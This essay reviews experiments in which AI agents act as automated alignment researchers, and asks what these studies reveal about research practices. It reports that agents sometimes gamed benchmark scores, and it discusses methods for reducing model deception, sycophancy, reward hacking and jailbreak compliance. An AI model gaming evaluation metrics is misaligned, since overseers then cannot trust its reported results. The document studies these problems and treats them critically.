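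The trial also set the tasks before random assignment. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or proposed changes to a program, and reported gains of 14–51%. But a developer can write longer code, or split one change into three, without achieving any more. Counting papers in a research programme has the same problem.

These results don't show that AI slows people down today, because the tools date from early 2025 and the developers averaged five years' experience on projects with very high standards. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to that setting.

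### When people won't work without the tool

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this trial AI cut the original developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

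METR doesn't trust these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks, and one admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

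Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI would cut six of them to 9 hours each and the other four to 3 hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If the developer holds back the four tasks that AI helps with most, the trial will show a saving of only 10%. Becker and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low for this reason, but they can't say by how much.

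Any practice that people rely on could cause the same trouble. A trial that asked alignment researchers to give up their weekly meetings with a mentor would probably lose the people who found those meetings most useful.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids part of the problem, because every participant had AI and none could hold back a task. METR gave everyone the same task, making a training script run faster, and eight hours of active working time. It randomly assigned each person one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. However, the pilot doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI, and it covers only one task, which had an obvious score.

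Speed is also a poor measure of value if a tool changes what people choose to do, so METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they were creating with AI. For example, if a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, the speed-up is tenfold, but if the dashboard was worth only two hours of the researcher's time, the gain in value is twofold. Asking about value is better than asking about speed, but the answers are still self-reported.

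Even a perfect version of these trials would only cover work that takes hours. To compare two ways of running an alignment team, you would need many teams to finish many projects, and the sample would be impractically large, as it was for a fair test of rare successes.

### Why automated researchers are easier to study

Automated researchers make such experiments much more practical. You can start 30 copies of the same AI agent on a problem, start another 30 with one thing changed, and compare the results within a few days. The copies are equally talented, so talent can't explain why one group does better. Unlike human researchers, they also don't refuse to join the less attractive group or leave before the experiment ends.

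Controlled experiments can also remedy survivorship bias by recording every attempt, including the failures, so anyone can calculate how often a practice worked.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes agents that recorded failed ideas and useless settings by default. Records of this kind help language models forecast experiments.

A complete log removes the bias only within one experiment, though. The researchers may have run many earlier versions while building the system, and they still decide which experiments to publish.

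### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In an experiment published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave a team of AI agents a real alignment problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Researchers imitate this by using a small language model, in place of a human, to teach a larger one. The larger model has to learn from the smaller one's answers without copying all its mistakes.

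The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (P − W) ÷ (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's performance, P is the strong model's performance after learning from the teacher, and C is the strong model's performance after learning from the correct answers. PGR is 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher and 1 if it did as well as it would have by learning from the correct answers.

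The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. For example, if the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, the humans' method would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' method 79.4%.

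This is a big improvement, but it doesn't show that the agents are four times as good at research. The two humans were building a baseline from known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit any number of solutions and see each score, so some of the 0.97 may come from picking the luckiest result.

Results on tasks the agents hadn't worked on are more convincing. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code.

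The team also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, but the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, while Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the best. It had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. They suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely and that a better attempt might work. The result is still a reason for caution about choosing a research practice by its results on small models, because the agents' methods often exploited features of the particular models and data.

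### Vague directions and free workflows

The experiment also compared two ways of organising a research team. In one team of nine, each agent got a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of training examples. In the other team, the agents chose their own directions.

The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished higher. The other agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, and their best PGR was a bit under three times the human score, so below 0.69.

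In effect, the experiment compared one team with one other team, not nine agents with nine, because the agents in each team shared their findings and code. If one agent had a lucky idea on the first day, the other eight could use it. You would need several teams of each kind to know how much of the difference was luck.

The evidence on workflow is weaker still. While building the system, the researchers tried making the agents follow fixed steps, from proposing an idea and writing a plan to running the full training and analysing the results. The agents did better without them. When an idea depended on a doubtful assumption, an agent free to choose its own steps would first check the assumption with a small test, whereas an agent following the fixed workflow had to go on to a full experiment.

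The researchers also gave agents a long list of specific ideas in advance, which worked much worse than giving them vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them were slow to change course.

These two findings come from development logs. Wen and colleagues call them preliminary and say they did not test them at full scale, though the same patterns appeared in many development runs. Anthropic's summary says that too much structure hurt progress "badly" but omits these caveats.

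### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) was a second, much larger study. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. Each team could work for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

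For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

This is the same idea as PGR, with a perfect score of 1 as the ceiling. They combined the shares from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which penalizes a method that does badly on any one of them. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is ∛(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1), or 40%. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

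The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered. In a separate test on jailbreaks, three teams each tried to improve a different single benchmark. All three succeeded, but their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks they hadn't worked on. The practice probably carries over to people, because the problem lies in the benchmark and a human team could have it just as easily.

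In a more realistic version by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4. But both figures cover only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and they come from the same kind of automated audit it was trying to do well on.

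### What the failed attempts reveal

The ten teams and some additional runs tested 1,601 methods, many of which failed. The full list helps correct two conclusions that someone who saw only the successful methods might draw.

Complicated methods seem to have scored higher mainly because complexity and scores both rose over time. When Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. Agents seem to have kept adding parts while something else produced most of the improvement.

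The other is that more training data helps. Methods for detecting and avoiding hallucination used about 2,800 examples, while those for social bias used about 300. But for most of the ten failures, the better methods used no more data than the worse ones. The clearest exception was power seeking, where the worst tenth of methods averaged 286 examples and the best tenth 530.

These are still only correlations, because the agents chose how much data to use and might have used more on methods that were already struggling. But the failed attempts are available to compare with the successful ones.

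### What 28 researchers proposed

For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

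The humans never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them. The agents could learn from each result, and each team had about 150 methods to choose from. To see how much this could inflate a score, suppose that 150 methods are equally good and that random errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will then be about 13 points too high, on average. (The errors in this study may have been smaller.)

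The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the best agent methods from several runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while all six human ideas averaged 20%. When Anthropic compares the best agent method with the best human idea, the agent method is ahead by only 20% in relative terms.

Chen and colleagues prefer the fairer interpretation that agents can find promising methods quickly and people can then improve them. They paid the humans $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees.

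### Starting from a human idea

The study then tested whether human ideas make a good starting point. In 30 runs, the agents began with a human idea, tried it faithfully and then changed or abandoned it as they liked. In another 30 runs on the same failures and models, they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

With 30 runs in each group, this test would detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations 80% of the time. A large benefit from human ideas therefore looks unlikely, but the test could have missed a small one.

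The test also doesn't show that human knowledge is useless, because both groups of agents began by reading papers, presumably nearly all written by people. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method relied on much the same mechanism. An agent that has read the literature gains little from being given an idea already implicit in it. The test didn't include a researcher who watches the results and suggests what to try next, which is closer to what a mentor does.

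### Removing one part at a time

Chen and colleagues also tested which parts of the set-up helped by repeating the work on sycophancy without some of them and comparing the best scores among the first 150 methods.

| Internet access | Literature review | Shared forum | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |

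Without the forum, where agents read each other's results, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the literature review lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%, in a comparison where neither team had internet access.

Each row is a single run, so the table is weak evidence that researchers should share results and read more papers, though that may be good advice. If the forum added 6 points, then by the same reasoning internet access took away 6 points, which is much harder to believe. Chen and colleagues say that scores varied more between repeats of the same set-up than between the different set-ups in the table.

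More runs would settle whether the forum makes a difference. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, about 16 runs with the forum and 16 without would give an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect. At $4 an hour per agent, a team of five agents working for 48 hours costs just under $1,000 in model fees, so all 32 runs would cost about $31,000 plus computing. That is less than the Long-Term Future Fund gave Robert Miles to make videos, and a comparable experiment on human teams would cost far more.

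### Does it help to spread out?

The April team did better when its agents started in different directions, but in August the breadth of ideas did not track performance. Both studies measured breadth with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of recent ideas that belong to family i, such as data filtering or self-training. H is 3 bits if ideas are spread evenly over eight families and 0 if they all belong to one.

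In August, breadth stayed flat or fell slightly during a run while scores rose. This is at most weak evidence that breadth doesn't matter, because Chen and colleagues plotted the best score so far, which can never fall. That score would rise even if a broader search would have raised it faster. Scores also reached about 80% of their final level in the first quarter of a run.

A separate experiment on jailbreaks is more informative. Seven teams started with no human idea, seven with one shared idea, and seven with a different idea for each of their five agents. The teams with five ideas began with more breadth than those with one (1.9 bits compared with 1.5), but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly equivalent to a 92% to 8% split between two families of ideas. The teams with no human idea finished slightly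 ahead, though the difference could easily be chance.

The April result could have been luck, since it compared only two teams. But both results could also be right. The August teams began with a review of published methods, and for problems like sycophancy a good method already existed. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique. In April, the existing methods had reached only 0.23, so there was more to gain from looking beyond them.

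The agents' starting points also differed, with vague directions in April and complete proposals in August. According to the April development logs, detailed ideas were worse starting points than vague directions, so the August experiment may have tested the less useful kind of variety.

Sharing results may explain why the August agents converged so fast. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) had groups of agents discuss research proposals and found that more communication made them converge sooner. When the groups grew from three agents to seven, the effective number of different ideas rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Sharing can't fully explain the difference between the two Anthropic studies, though, because the April agents also shared their results.

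Other evidence is mixed. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that agents with more varied ideas did better on a set of machine learning tasks. The paper's own study compared ten versions of an agent that generates research ideas and found no difference in novelty that survived a correction for the number of comparisons. The correction is necessary because nine independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 37% chance of at least one false alarm.

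Demanding novelty had mixed results in the August study too. When the agents could only try ideas that another model rated as surprising, their best score on sycophancy rose from 23% to 34%, and on power seeking it stayed at 41%. But in the audits, the more novel method did worse on sycophancy and much better on power seeking. The benchmark scores alone would have misled anyone choosing between the two ways of working, which is the usual danger with a surrogate outcome.

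### From agents to people

Thirty runs of the same model are a bit like 30 observations of one researcher. They can show quite precisely what helps that model, but not what helps other models, let alone people. For example, a workflow that holds back Claude Opus 4.6 might help a student on a first project.

Agents also have different weaknesses from human researchers. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared 219,655 ideas from AI agents with human papers in the same research areas. The agents' ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers, and about 21% closer to the papers the agents had started from than later human papers were. All but one of the models were fairly small, but the exception, GPT-5.4, had a larger gap in breadth than the average.

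Part of the gap may come from comparing untested ideas with published papers, since journals are unlikely to publish near-duplicates. But if agents do tend to pursue similar ideas, assigning them different directions, as the April researchers did, may help them more than it would help nine people with different training and interests, who may already pursue varied ideas.

Some practices, such as tolerating failure, work through motivation, and we can't learn much about those from experiments on agents. An agent doesn't need an income, and it won't give up research after a rejected grant application. Findings about the research problem itself, such as the danger of using only one benchmark, should carry over to people better than findings about what keeps a researcher working well.

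The agents in both studies also sometimes gamed the score. People do this too, but probably in different ways and at different rates, so a safeguard that works for one group may be wrong for the other.

Practices that seem promising could then go to a small trial with people. METR's fixed-task design would work for some of them. For example, 40 researchers could spend a day on the same problem, with half assigned to a fixed workflow and half free to work as they liked. The agent experiments would help choose the two or three practices worth that much human time.

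### When nobody can check the answer reliably

In both Anthropic studies, the researchers chose problems where a computer could score each attempt. Anthropic says that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Aleksandr Bowkis and others, 2026), which Chen and colleagues cite, argues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets their mistakes pass unnoticed.

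Experiments on research practices also need a reliable outcome measure to tell which practice is better. Suppose one method produces sound safety arguments 50% of the time, and another does so 40% of the time but makes its unsound arguments more persuasive. Reviewers accept 80% of the sound arguments from both methods, but they accept 20% of the unsound arguments from the first and 60% of those from the second. Overall, they accept 50% of the first method's arguments and 68% of the second's, so an experiment that measured acceptance would favor the method that produces sound arguments less often.

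Reviewers will then accept 50% of arguments from the first method (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) and 68% from the second (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6). The worse method scores higher, and repeating the experiment would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong answer. Before comparing the methods, they would need to test the reviewers on arguments with known mistakes, including some as persuasive as those the agents produce.
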